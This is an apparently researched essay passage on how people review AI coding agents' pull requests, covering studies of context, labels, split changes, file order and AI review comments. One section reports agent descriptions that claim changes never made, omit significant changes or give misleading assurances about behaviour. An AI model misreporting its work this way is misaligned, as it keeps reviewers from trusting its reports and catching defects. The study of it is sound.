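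In another case, the change dealt with Google Pay in the code for one payment company, and the search returned similar code for a different company. Code that resembles a change often doesn't depend on it. For the shop's `stock_level`, a search by similar meaning might return a price lookup function, which is built the same way, and miss the checkout, which uses the result but does something quite different.

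Zhang and colleagues attribute such comments to the irrelevant code, but they base this on reading examples and don't report how many wrong comments that code caused. One of their examples is also doubtful. Claude, which could search the repository itself in this case, criticised a line that uses Python's `find` to test whether a text contains "cha". The researchers call the problem made up and suggest that surrounding code misled the model. But `find` returns −1 when "cha" is absent, and Python treats −1 as true, so the test succeeds when it should fail. Claude's comment therefore seems correct, whatever the bug's practical consequences.

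### Reviewers that search for themselves

Zhang and colleagues also ran the five models inside Claude Code, where a model can look through the repository as it chooses. The share of Claude Sonnet 4.5's comments that matched the answer key rose from 9% to 40%, but the model found only 10% to 14% of the listed issues (the paper's figures are inconsistent), compared with 43% without any added code. Four of the five models found a somewhat larger share of the issues that needed wider context than of those visible in the changed lines, the reverse of the pattern without added code.

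The instructions, as well as the ability to search, could explain these differences. The researchers told the models in Claude Code not to report style preferences, general concerns about quality, or anything they weren't certain of. They told the models in the other set-ups to comment on maintainability and readability. A reviewer following the Claude Code instructions will write fewer comments and miss more of the listed issues, even when reading the same code.

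In *SWE-PRBench*, Kumar (2026) tested eight AI models on 350 merged pull requests to see how many of the issues raised by human reviewers they could find. With the diff and a short summary, they found between 15% and 31%. All eight did worse when the prompt also contained information about how the code runs, and worse again when it also listed the relevant tests. The biggest losses were in issues that depend on unchanged code in the same file, which the extra information should have made easier to find.

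Kumar believes that the extra material dilutes the model's attention. But his prompts were very short, at about 2,000 tokens (the fragments of text that models process) for the diff with a summary and 2,500 for the fullest version. A typical change in the collection added 158 lines and removed 22. At very roughly ten tokens a line, that diff would take up most of the shortest prompt, and larger diffs are unlikely to have fitted in full. Even the fullest version contained far less than a real repository, although Kumar compares it to reviewing with the whole project open.

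The way he sorted issues by difficulty may also hide the value of context. He decided whether the evidence for an issue was in the diff by looking at which line the reviewer had commented on. A reviewer who noticed the broken checkout would probably comment on `return 0`, because the author has to change that line. The issue would then count as visible in the diff, even though the reviewer had found it outside the diff.

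OpenAI reports the opposite result for an AI reviewer it developed for its own code. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that people can no longer thoroughly check everything coding agents write. According to the summary of a talk of the same title, Trębacz (2025) said that a reviewer with repository-wide context significantly outperforms one that sees only the diff. ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025), a secondhand account, adds that OpenAI trained the reviewer for this task, let it run code, and prioritized avoiding false alarms over finding more defects.

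The same account reports that authors at OpenAI changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This figure doesn't measure what share of problems the reviewer caught or how much repository access contributed. OpenAI sells the tool, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

These results can all be true because the reviewers had different kinds of access. In the first two studies, they mostly received a few extra pieces of text that somebody else's program had selected, while OpenAI's reviewer could decide what to look for and test its suspicion. A reviewer can check for the gift card defect by running the checkout with a gift card in the basket, but can't settle the question by reading three similar-looking functions.

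### When more context helps and when it distracts

More context is most likely to help when a change alters something that other code can rely on, such as the value a function returns, the error it raises, the order of a list or the format of a saved file. The reviewer can then check whether the code that uses it still works. If the agent had only renamed the variable `record` inside `stock_level`, no other file could depend on that name, and the reviewer would learn nothing from opening the checkout.

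Context distracts when the reviewer has no specific question about the code. Every additional file takes time to read, and in the jEdit experiment people already spent much less time per line on larger changes. A reviewer who reads four neighbouring files to get a feeling for the project might overlook an off-by-one error in the diff. They might also comment on weaknesses in those files that predate the change.

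The effort also depends on how widely the project uses the changed code. If three places call `stock_level`, a reviewer can check them all in a few minutes. If 300 do, nobody will read them all, and a careful reviewer might instead ask for a smaller change. For example, the agent could have left `stock_level` alone and made the warehouse page count a missing stock record as zero, which would have fixed the crash without affecting any other caller.

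## Do the agent's explanation and the "written by AI" label change what reviewers catch?

For the change that broke gift card sales, the agent could have written either of these descriptions:

- "Products without a stock record now count as zero, which fixes the crash on the warehouse page."
- "`stock_level` now returns 0 instead of `None` for products without a stock record. I have not checked the other code that calls it."

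Both explanations are accurate. A reviewer who reads the second knows to search for other callers and has a good chance of finding the broken checkout. A reviewer who reads the first can look at the diff, see that missing records now count as zero, and approve. An explanation can therefore direct reviewers to the risky part of a change, or lead them to check only that the code matches the explanation. Most of the evidence on which effect is stronger comes from logged defects, comments and merges in projects where nobody knew the total number of defects.

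### Annotated reviews at Cisco

In about 15% of the Cisco reviews, the author had added notes for the reviewers before the review began. Reviewers recorded barely any defects in these changes, according to Smart Bear's article on AgileConnection, which offers two opposite explanations. Authors go over their code again when they explain it, and may fix mistakes before anyone else sees them. Or the notes may narrow what reviewers think about. If the author points out where the code calls a certain function, the reviewer confirms that it does, but doesn't ask whether it should.

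To decide between these explanations, Smart Bear read 300 randomly chosen reviews that had such notes. It clearly favoured the first, because in many cases reviewers had argued with the notes or thought about effects elsewhere in the code. Since 375 of the 2,500 reviews (15%) had notes, this sample would include most of them. But Smart Bear's blog post describes a sample of 300 drawn from all 2,500 reviews, which it used to count defects. If both accounts refer to the same sample, only about 45 of the 300 would have had notes.

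The check shows that notes don't stop everyone from thinking, but the article doesn't give the number of reviews in which people argued or looked further, or a comparison with reviews without notes. The favoured explanation is also about what authors did before the review, but the article has no record of the mistakes they fixed then.

Both effects could have occurred together. Suppose, using invented numbers, that writing notes leads authors to remove half of their defects, but reviewers' detection rate falls from 60% to 15%. For every 100 defects authors originally made, reviewers would then find 7 or 8 instead of 60, which would look like "barely any". Yet 42 or 43 would get through, compared with 40 without notes. A steep fall in recorded defects is therefore compatible with no improvement in the merged code.

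Authors who write notes may also be more careful to begin with, or may write them mainly for certain kinds of change. A good note can answer a question that would otherwise have led the author to clarify a code comment, and Smart Bear counted such clarifications as defects.

The benefit Smart Bear reported, if real, came from people rereading their own work. An agent's description brings the same benefit only if the agent rechecks the change while writing it. The experiment on AI-written tests gives some reason to doubt that it does, since models found fewer faults when they wrote tests in the same session as the faulty code. An agent that has misunderstood a task may well write a clear explanation based on that misunderstanding.

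### How agents describe their changes

Agents' descriptions differ a good deal in style. Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Coding Agents Communicate*, compared 33,596 pull requests by five agents, using measures such as the description's length and its number of headings, lists, code blocks, emojis and polite phrases.

| Agent | Typical description | Merged | Median time until merged or closed |
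|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | Many headings and lists | 82.6% | About 1 minute |
| Cursor | Mostly plain text, polite | 65.2% | 54 minutes |
| Claude Code | Long, with emojis | 59.0% | About 2 hours |
| Devin | Few headings and lists | 53.8% | 8.9 hours |
| GitHub Copilot | Long, with many code blocks | 43.0% | 13 hours |

Watanabe and colleagues suggest that clear organisation helps reviewers understand a change faster, but they acknowledge that the better-organised pull requests may just contain easier changes or better code. The study covers only five agents, and only Codex used much structure, so something else about Codex could explain its results. Half of its pull requests were merged or closed within about a minute, which leaves little time to read a description, let alone the code. Some developers may have checked the work before they opened the pull request, but others may not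 have checked it, since Duma and colleagues found that most agent pull requests get no recorded review.

The time until a person first commented is a better measure of how reviewers respond. The agent accounted for only about 2% of the variation in that time, and only 7,408 of the pull requests (22%) received a comment from a person. The tone of the comments was not a good guide to the outcome either. Cursor's pull requests drew the highest share of negative comments but had the second-highest merge rate.

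If a well-organised description does speed up approval, it might do so by making the change easier to check or by making reviewers feel less need to check it. Merge rates and waiting times would look the same in both cases.

### Descriptions that don't match the code

Most agent-written descriptions are at least about the right subject. Ogenrwot and Businge measured how closely descriptions matched the diffs in meaning, and agents scored slightly higher than people on both of their measures (0.94 against 0.93, and 0.83 against 0.78). Pham and Ghaleb (2026), in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, found that agents scored slightly higher than people on similarity for individual commit messages (0.72 against 0.68), but slightly lower for summaries of whole pull requests (0.86 against 0.88). A false sentence that uses the right words can score well on such measures.

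Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, looked more directly for mismatches between descriptions and code. Their program checked whether a description's length suited the amount of changed code, whether the kinds of files it mentioned had changed, and whether its wording fitted the type of task. It flagged 406 of 23,247 agent pull requests (1.7%).

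The true share of misaligned descriptions is probably higher. Two of the researchers judged 600 descriptions, and the published accuracy figures imply that they found 42 clearly misaligned with the code. The program had flagged 23 of these, missed 19, and wrongly flagged 8 others. Correcting for both kinds of error gives about 2.4%. However, the sample contained unusually many low-scoring descriptions, so the program may miss a larger proportion in practice. If misaligned descriptions are as common among all unflagged descriptions as among the unflagged ones in the sample, the share is nearly 5%.

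Gong and colleagues also classified 432 descriptions that did not fully match the code changes. In 45%, the agent described changes it had not made. Another 22% left out significant changes, and 19% consisted of generic or placeholder text.

Comparing the description with the diff is a good way to catch invented changes. If the shop's agent writes that it added a test for buying a gift card, a reviewer who looks for the test will find that it doesn't exist. The comparison doesn't catch a false statement about behaviour, such as "The checkout handles gift cards as before", because no line in the diff contradicts it. The statement also gives the reviewer a reason not to open the checkout file. The program would probably not flag it either, because it mentions no missing files and fits a bug fix.

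Maintainers merged 28% of the flagged pull requests and 80% of the others, but much of this gap comes from Copilot and may not show that reviewers noticed misleading descriptions. Copilot opened 234 of the 406 flagged pull requests, and only 8 of those were merged. Without Copilot, the merge rates were about 62% and 82%. Many of the Copilot pull requests may have been unfinished, since the researchers advise reviewers to check for an empty diff and for markers such as "WIP" (work in progress). Maintainers can close an empty pull request without spotting a false claim in its description.

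Gong and colleagues still found lower acceptance of the flagged pull requests after adjusting for size, type of task and agent. But reviewers seldom put objections in writing. The flagged pull requests averaged 0.37 comments, compared with 0.64 for the others. For agents other than Copilot, maintainers merged most of the flagged changes. Some of these probably contained good code with a careless description, and the study can't show how many contained defects.

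### Longer looks at labelled code

Labelling code as AI-written may change how reviewers read it. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* tested this with 32 practitioners from 20 organisations, using an eye tracker to record where they looked. People had written all the code before ChatGPT and Copilot existed. The researchers marked seven segments, of 2 to 25 lines, as the work of a fictional tool, CodeForgeAI, and each segment carried the label for only some participants. Any difference in how people read a segment therefore came from the label, not from the quality of the code.

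Participants looked longer at labelled code. The label added about 5 seconds to an average of 15 in one six-line segment, and about 15 seconds, or 60%, in a 25-line segment. For simple code the difference was negligible. The researchers also measured how far the eyes jumped between stops, because short jumps suggest close reading and long ones suggest skimming. The label had no detectable effect on jump length, and they concluded that people spent more time on labelled code but didn't read it more thoroughly.

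That conclusion depends on treating the length of the jumps as a measure of thoroughness. Someone who reads a difficult condition twice makes jumps of the same length as someone who reads it once, but may be more likely to see that it is wrong. Counting the defects people found would have been more informative. The researchers planted several in each file, such as wrong variables and faulty checks, but they told participants that their performance wouldn't be assessed, and they didn't analyse what people found. They may still be able to count the defects found from participants' comments and approval decisions, but they can't share the raw data for others to do so.

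The experiment also didn't test the label alone, because each label included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code. Of the 32 participants, 14 said they used the prompt. Seven read it as documentation, five treated it as a requirement to check the code against, and two did both. One function's name and prompt described a conversion from Celsius to Kelvin, but its docstring gave Fahrenheit. A reviewer who compares the prompt with the code has a good chance of noticing the mismatch.

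A prompt can be a better reference than an agent's description because a person wrote it before the code existed. A reviewer who reads the maintainer's original request can check whether the change does what the maintainer wanted, while the agent's description gives only the agent's account of what it did.

Twelve participants said they looked for different things in labelled code. Those who trusted AI more tended to expect logical mistakes from people and untidy code from AI, so they concentrated on style, while those who trusted it less concentrated on the logic. If these statements are accurate, the same label could help one reviewer find a faulty condition and lead another to overlook it. The effect may also depend on what else is on the screen. The paper cites an earlier eye-tracking study by Bertram and colleagues, in which reviewers looked less at the code and more at the tests when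 a patch was labelled as machine-written.

### Telling people that Copilot wrote the code

An earlier experiment did count bugs. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, gave 28 people, mostly students, three small Java projects containing code written by GitHub Copilot. They told only 14 of them where the code came from. Everyone had 20 minutes per project to find and repair mistakes, such as code that created a lion with feathers.

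The group told that an AI had written the code fixed 57.7% of the 12 bugs, or about seven per person, compared with 44.6%, or about five per person, in the group that wasn't told (p = 0.042). The informed group did better on eight of the bugs, equally well on three and worse on one. Of the 14 people who weren't told, 11 said afterwards that they hadn't realised an AI had written the code.

This is the clearest sign that knowing about AI authorship helps people catch defects, but it may not carry over to reviewing pull requests:

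- Every piece of generated code that participants had to check contained at least one bug. Suspicion always paid off, and nobody could raise a false alarm by rejecting a correct piece. If knowing the source merely makes people more suspicious, they would also reject more good code in an ordinary project.
- Participants had to repair the code, not just judge it. Those who knew that Copilot had written it also used Copilot more often, so some of the difference may come from better repairs.
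- With 14 people in each group, a few stronger programmers could have made much of the difference. Twelve of the 28 had only just finished an introductory Java course.

The informed group also reported a heavier mental workload. People may be able to sustain the extra effort for three short laboratory tasks, but perhaps not when they review 40 agent pull requests in a week.

### What 239 practitioners say they do

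Reviewers say they are much stricter with AI-written changes. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners the same questions about pull requests written by people and by AI. Of these practitioners, 78% had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. They seem to be the same respondents whom Rahman and colleagues asked about changes that had passed CI, so their reluctance to accept such changes from an AI is not independent evidence.

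Before looking at a change in detail, 64.9% of respondents trusted AI-written changes less than human-written ones, 24.3% trusted both equally, and 10.9% trusted AI-written changes more. The next two questions were about what most often convinces them to approve a change, and what they typically do when part of a change is probably fine but they can't verify it in the time available.

| | Human-written | AI-written |
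|---|---|---|
| **What convinces them to approve** | | |
| Their own reasoning through all critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Tests that cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| An explanation of the change | 15.9% | 8.8% |
| **What they do if doubt remains** | | |
| Block the change until somebody resolves it | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Ask for specific evidence | 44.7% | 28.7% |
| Approve and record the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |

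The fall in the share convinced by an explanation was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but other answers are consistent with it. When respondents ranked eight review activities by the time they take, understanding a change's purpose from its description fell from an average position of 2.98 for human-written changes to 4.01 for AI-written ones, while running the code rose from 5.98 to 4.91. One respondent wrote, "I don't trust LLM-generated evidence, only code."

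If reviewers behave like this, an agent's description is unlikely to make them check only whether the code matches it. But they may also ignore a useful warning, such as the one about the unchecked callers of `stock_level`.

The survey is good evidence of which standards reviewers endorse and what bothers them. Of the 158 people who explained why AI-written changes are harder to approve, 40.5% mentioned missing knowledge of the project and 29.1% mentioned code that looks right but isn't. The survey is weaker evidence of what reviewers do. Every question about human-written changes came first, with the AI version on the same page, which invites contrasting answers. Some answers are also hard to reconcile. Respondents were much more likely to say they would rely on their own reasoning through critical cases for AI-written code, yet fewer said they would check difficult logic by simulating it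 in their heads (46.2%, compared with 56.4% for human-written code). They may do more of that reasoning while running the code, or the answers may depend on the wording of the questions.

In experiments, reviewers treat human and AI code more similarly than these answers suggest. Rahman and colleagues cite a study by Huang and colleagues in which 37 students accepted pull requests labelled as machine-written only slightly less often. In the experiment with 385 participants, the label had no detectable effect on decisions. In the eye-tracking study, 20 of the 32 participants said the label hadn't changed how they reviewed, but even they tended to give the labelled code some extra attention.

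Stricter standards would also delay correct changes, an effect the survey didn't measure. The question about remaining doubt described code that was "probably not wrong". If one in ten such changes were faulty, a reviewer who blocked 100 of them would stop 10 faulty changes and hold up 90 correct ones.

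## Which ways of presenting a change have been shown to help?

Very few experiments have measured how the presentation of a change affects the number of defects reviewers find. In those experiments, splitting a mixed change may have reduced false alarms, and reading the tests first helped reviewers find defects in the tests, but neither clearly helped them find more defects in the rest of the code. Comments from an AI tool seem to have replaced part of the reviewers' own search. Researchers have so far collected only opinions on the newest proposals, which are for large agent-written changes.

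### Splitting a mixed change

If the shop's agent fixes the warehouse page and, in the same pull request, moves a function that six other files use, the reviewer must check both whether the fix is right and whether the move broke anything, with the two changes mixed together in the diff. Separate pull requests would let the reviewer check one change at a time.

Di Biase and colleagues tested the effect of splitting a change into two pull requests, with 12 professional developers and 16 graduate students. Participants first added three small features to a Java version of an arcade game, about 3,000 lines long, to learn the code. They then reviewed about 100 changed lines in seven files, where the researchers had planted three defects. Some of the lines gave one of the game's enemies new behaviour, and the others moved a method that all the enemies shared into a common place. Half of the participants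 reviewed the change as a single pull request and half as two.

| | One mixed pull request | Two separate pull requests | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects found, out of 42 chances | 20 (48%) | 17 (40%) | 0.6 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 | 0.4 |
| Review time (average minutes) | 14.2 | 13.4 | 0.66 |

The result in the first row leaves open whether splitting affects detection. Even if the 84 chances to find a defect were all independent, the data would be compatible with splitting lowering the detection rate by 28 percentage points or raising it by 14. Only one person found the third defect, so the comparison effectively depends on the other two.

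The experiment's main positive result, the drop in false alarms, is fragile. The published averages and spreads imply that six of the 14 people who saw the mixed change raised one false alarm each, compared with one of the 14 who saw it split. Fisher's exact test, which suits such small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.08 for that difference instead of the published 0.03. The researchers also compared several other outcomes and deliberately didn't correct for the number of tests.

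One false alarm came from a reviewer who objected that only one class used a certain method, when other classes used it too. A search for the method would have shown this. Di Biase and colleagues watched screen recordings of the reviews and found that people who saw the split version opened more related files. They think this explains why those reviewers were more accurate, but their counts give the explanation limited support. Three of the six false alarms in the mixed group came from people who had checked the change without opening related code. The other three came from people who had looked at related code, as did the only false alarm in the split group.

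Splitting the change did not measurably increase review time, even though reviewers had to open two pull requests and orient themselves twice. In an older experiment by Tao and Kim, with 18 students and a tool that divides changes automatically, the students also did better on review tasks with divided changes and took about as long, according to di Biase and colleagues. Neither experiment measured how much work dividing a change takes the author. Di Biase and colleagues also note that the change they used was of ordinary size and that the benefits might be greater for larger changes, or for maintainers who review many changes a day.

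### Changing the order of the files

GitHub's alphabetical file list often separates a function from its tests and from the code that calls it. In *Breaking the Alphabet*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) asked developers what they think of this order. They emailed 6,157 contributors to 182 open-source projects, encouraged them to pass the survey on, and analysed 1,355 responses from 67 countries.

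Of the survey respondents who rated alphabetical file order, 10.2% considered it optimal, 53.9% considered it suboptimal, and the rest were neutral. Respondents who read files alphabetically liked that order no better than those who didn't.

| | Yes | Maybe | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read files in alphabetical order | 8% | 63% | 29% |
| Use another order | 8% | 51% | 41% |

The paper's summary says 63.9% of respondents were concerned that the default order may make them miss bugs, but that figure combines "yes" and "maybe", and only about 8% said yes. The summary also says 57.6% of developers report more context switching and fatigue because of alphabetical order, but in the body of the paper 57.6% is the share who use a different order. Rahman and colleagues repeat both figures in their later study of bug fixes. "No" answers aren't reliable either, since most people in the file-position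 experiment didn't believe position had affected them.

The survey is better evidence about what reviewers would like. The most popular requests were to order files by dependency (489 mentions), group them by module (452), link related files (427), and put the most critical changes first (405). Only 19 people wanted the author to choose the order. About 41% of those asked already rearrange files in their heads or with other tools. One described keeping the next three to six files of their own order in mind, which is a lot to remember on top of the code.

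No way of ordering a change has yet reliably helped people find more defects, and showing related parts together made no clear difference in the jEdit experiment. *Breaking the Alphabet* also cites work by Bagirov and colleagues, who showed that sorting files by the size of the change moves critical or error-prone files towards the top. This doesn't show what reviewers notice in those files.

Reordering also takes attention away from the files it moves down, so any benefit depends on how well the tool can guess where the defect is. Shuffling two files at random would not help on average. At the detection rates in the file-position experiment (57% for the first file and 40% for the last), a tool that put the faulty file first three times out of four would help reviewers find about four percentage points more of the defects than random ordering would.

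Reordering the list of changed files can't help a reviewer notice a file that isn't in it. About 22% of the survey's respondents said they struggle to verify that a change is complete, and one described this as finding the files that should have changed but didn't. The checkout code that stopped selling gift cards is an example of such a file.

### Reading the tests first

Some teams ask reviewers to read a change's tests before the code they test. Davila and Nunes summarise a controlled experiment by Spadini and colleagues in which reviewers who started with the tests found the same proportion of defects in the production code and more defects in the test code.

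Reviewers found more defects in the tests without finding a smaller proportion of the production defects, though many reviewers care less about tests. Finding test defects matters more in agent pull requests, because an agent's tests often repeat its misunderstanding of the task. A reviewer who reads the shop agent's test first might ask whether zero is the right average before the code makes it look natural. But the experiment covered defects in tests that people review in the ordinary way, and it doesn't show that reading a wrong expectation early makes reviewers question it.

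### Checklists

A checklist gives reviewers questions to answer about every change, such as whether other code uses a value that has changed. *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024), a survey of the research, concludes that checklists help with complex reviews but may make people do worse on simpler ones.

This is plausible. The question about changed values would have led a reviewer of `stock_level` to look at the checkout. If a change only renamed a variable, the same reviewer would spend time on ten questions that don't apply, and might stop reading after ticking every box. So a single checklist for all pull requests would probably help with some and get in the way of others. The survey doesn't specify how complex a change has to be before a checklist helps, so teams can't use it to set a threshold.

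### Comments from an AI tool

Many projects now show reviewers an AI model's comments next to the diff. The best experiment on how these comments affect reviewers is in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, where 29 developers with an average of 11 years' programming experience reviewed Java or Python programs of 75 to 528 lines. They reviewed complete programs rather than diffs. The programs together contained 48 planted issues, most of which concerned structure or documentation.

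Each developer reviewed up to three programs under different conditions. They had no help in one condition, started from a review by ChatGPT (running GPT-4) in another, and started from a review that listed every planted issue in the third. The researchers wrote this last review themselves, had ChatGPT rephrase it, and told the developers it was automatic, to simulate a much better tool than existed in 2024. The analysis covers 24 reviews per condition.

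| | No comments | ChatGPT's review | Review listing every planted issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted issues found (typical review) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Issues reported (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Of these, taken from the supplied review | – | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Of these, added by the developer | 7.7 | 4.7 | 5.6 |
| Total time (average minutes) | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| Confidence in the review (out of 5) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

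People who started from ChatGPT's review reported more issues in total than people without help, but no more of the planted ones. ChatGPT's reviews already contained 42% of the planted issues on average, and the developers raised that only to 50%. If they had searched the rest of the code as well as people without help did, they would have found about half of the remaining 58% and reached roughly 71%. That estimate is too high, because the issues ChatGPT missed were probably harder for people too. Still, the gap between 50% and 71% suggests that many developers did not do a full search of their own.

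Developers who started from a supplied review tended to stay near the lines it mentioned. Those given ChatGPT's review commented on 371 different lines between them, compared with 484 for those without help, whose comments also covered more varied places from person to person. ChatGPT missed an error in a number-conversion program that used base 8 instead of base 16, and a reviewer who mostly checks the places ChatGPT mentioned has little chance of noticing it.

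The evidence is weaker than the researchers' warning to companies implies. Their statistical model is consistent with ChatGPT's review doing anything from halving to doubling the odds of finding a planted issue. With 24 reviews per condition, the study could easily have missed a real benefit or harm.

Reviews with either kind of help took about 15 minutes longer on average, but the times varied so much that the differences were not statistically significant. Still, the supplied reviews fairly clearly didn't save time. Even with a perfect list, developers had to read each comment and check it against the code.

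The experiment provides little evidence about false alarms. Developers kept 89% of ChatGPT's issues on average, which the researchers take as a sign that most were valid. But keeping a comment takes no effort, and the researchers didn't add wrong comments to see whether developers would delete them. Two outside developers rated ChatGPT's extra issues as less severe than the planted issues (1.6 versus 2.2 on a scale of 1 to 3), although their ratings agreed only moderately.

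In real projects, people act on far fewer AI comments. Zhong and colleagues found that projects adopted 16.6% of AI reviewers' code suggestions, compared with 56.5% of people's. Between 85% and 87% of the conversations that an AI reviewer started ended with its first comment. The 16.6% is compatible with the 89% because keeping a comment in a review is much easier than changing the code to satisfy it. Neither figure is a detection rate, because an author may ignore a correct warning or adopt a pointless suggestion. Zhong and colleagues also found that the AI suggestions projects adopted increased the size and complexity of the code more than people's suggestions did.

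Spadini and colleagues had 85 people, 57 of them practitioners, review a change either with or without an existing comment on it. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* reports that existing comments can help people find particular types of bug they would otherwise overlook. Fregnan and colleagues add that the comment did not make reviewers miss other types of defect. A single comment about a missing check might remind a reviewer to look for similar mistakes, while a list of nine comments may look like a finished review.

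The paper on the ChatGPT experiment recommends showing automatic comments only after reviewers have submitted their own. Reviewers would search the code without a list to follow, and the tool could still add what they had missed. This seems sensible, but it would take at least as long as an unaided review plus the time to read the comments, and the experiment did not test it.

### Pointing reviewers to affected code

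A tool can also show reviewers which other code a change may affect and let them judge it. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* summarises the most encouraging experiment of this kind, by Hanam and colleagues. They gave 11 practitioners and students two JavaScript reviews each, one with SemCIA, a tool that analyses the impact of a change, and one without it. With the tool, participants worked quickly and found more bugs.

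Such a tool could help in the gift card example by listing the checkout as code that depends on `stock_level`. The finding also fits the mixed results for AI reviewers, which seemed to benefit more from code they had a reason to look at than from code that only resembled the change. But 22 reviews by 11 people are very little evidence, and small experiments tend to get attention when they happen to come out well. The same summary lists a much larger experiment, in which 183 undergraduates did 915 reviews using either ordinary review tools or versions with game-like rewards. The rewards had no effect on review quality.

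Several other experiments in that summary used a questionnaire to test whether a tool helped people understand a change, and didn't count the defects they found. People can understand a change and still miss defects in it. In di Biase and colleagues' experiment, participants mostly answered questions about the purpose of the change correctly but found fewer than half of its defects.

### Layers and risk signals for agent-written changes

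Agents can change ten files at once. In *Trust-Calibrated Code Review*, Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026) worked with practitioners to design a way of reviewing such changes. The researchers collaborated with JetBrains, which makes programming tools and sells a coding agent, and several of them work there. Seventeen practitioners who had reviewed multi-file AI changes attended a first workshop on the problems they face, and seven returned to sketch solutions.

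The resulting workflow has three levels:

- An overview shows the whole change as a diagram of the affected parts of the system or of the flow of data. It also offers a guided explanation of the agent's choices.
- At the file level, the tool marks how risky each file and line is to change, and a second AI model acts as a "judge" that gives red, yellow or green lights for possible problems.
- At the lowest level, the tool divides the change into chunks. A chunk is the smallest set of edits that can go in together without breaking the build or the tests. Each chunk comes with the part of the request and of the agent's reasoning that led to it.

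The idea is that reviewers should spend their effort where the risk is highest. The researchers argue that an agent's guesses look as certain as its high-confidence code, so people have to treat every line as equally suspect. They call the missing ability trust calibration.

In the first workshop, participants sorted 64 notes about their problems into groups and voted on how dangerous each group was. The group about trust got 12 of the 17 votes for "dangerous". But when the researchers later sorted the notes by topic, the most common problems were broken code (13 notes) and code that didn't do what the person wanted (8). The researchers set both aside as problems for the agent to solve while it writes the code, but reviewers are supposed to catch them.

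The researchers evaluated the design by surveying people who had watched an animated demonstration of a partly working prototype. They received 97 responses and discarded 54 that they judged to be written by AI, based on signs such as completion times and similar wording. About a third of the remaining 43 came from people who had attended one of the workshops. On a scale of 1 to 5, the overview scored 3.50, the file level 3.69 and the chunks 3.91. Most respondents (72%) said they would use such a tool, 63% expected to put less effort into review, and 52% expected to put less effort into judging how far to trust the code.

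These are opinions about a video, and nobody reviewed a change with the tool, so there are no figures for defects found, false alarms or time taken. Heander and colleagues say that they measured perceived usefulness and that only hands-on use could show whether the design changes what reviewers do. Participants who helped design the workflow, or who volunteered because they like AI tools, may also have rated it generously.

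Chunks resemble the split pull requests that di Biase and colleagues tested, which may have reduced false alarms without making reviews longer. However, the tool decides which changes belong together by checking whether the code builds and the tests pass. The shop has no test that buys a gift card, so the tool would accept the one-line change to `stock_level` as a chunk on its own.

The risk signals depend on a guess about where defects are. The participants suggested that a file or line is riskier if people have rarely changed it. Rahman and colleagues cite research that uses a different sign, the number of bugs that earlier pull requests fixed in a file. A file that developers often repair would look fairly safe by the first rule and dangerous by the second. The workshops didn't compare either rule with actual defects.

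A wrong signal might do more harm than no signal. Developers who had ChatGPT's review seem to have searched less in the places it didn't mention, and marking code as safe encourages them more directly to move on. A fair test would plant defects both in parts the tool marks as risky and in parts it marks as safe, then compare reviewers who use the tool with reviewers who have only the ordinary diff. If those using the tool find more of the defects in the risky parts but fewer of those in the safe parts, the overall benefit will depend on how many real defects are in code the tool marks as safe.
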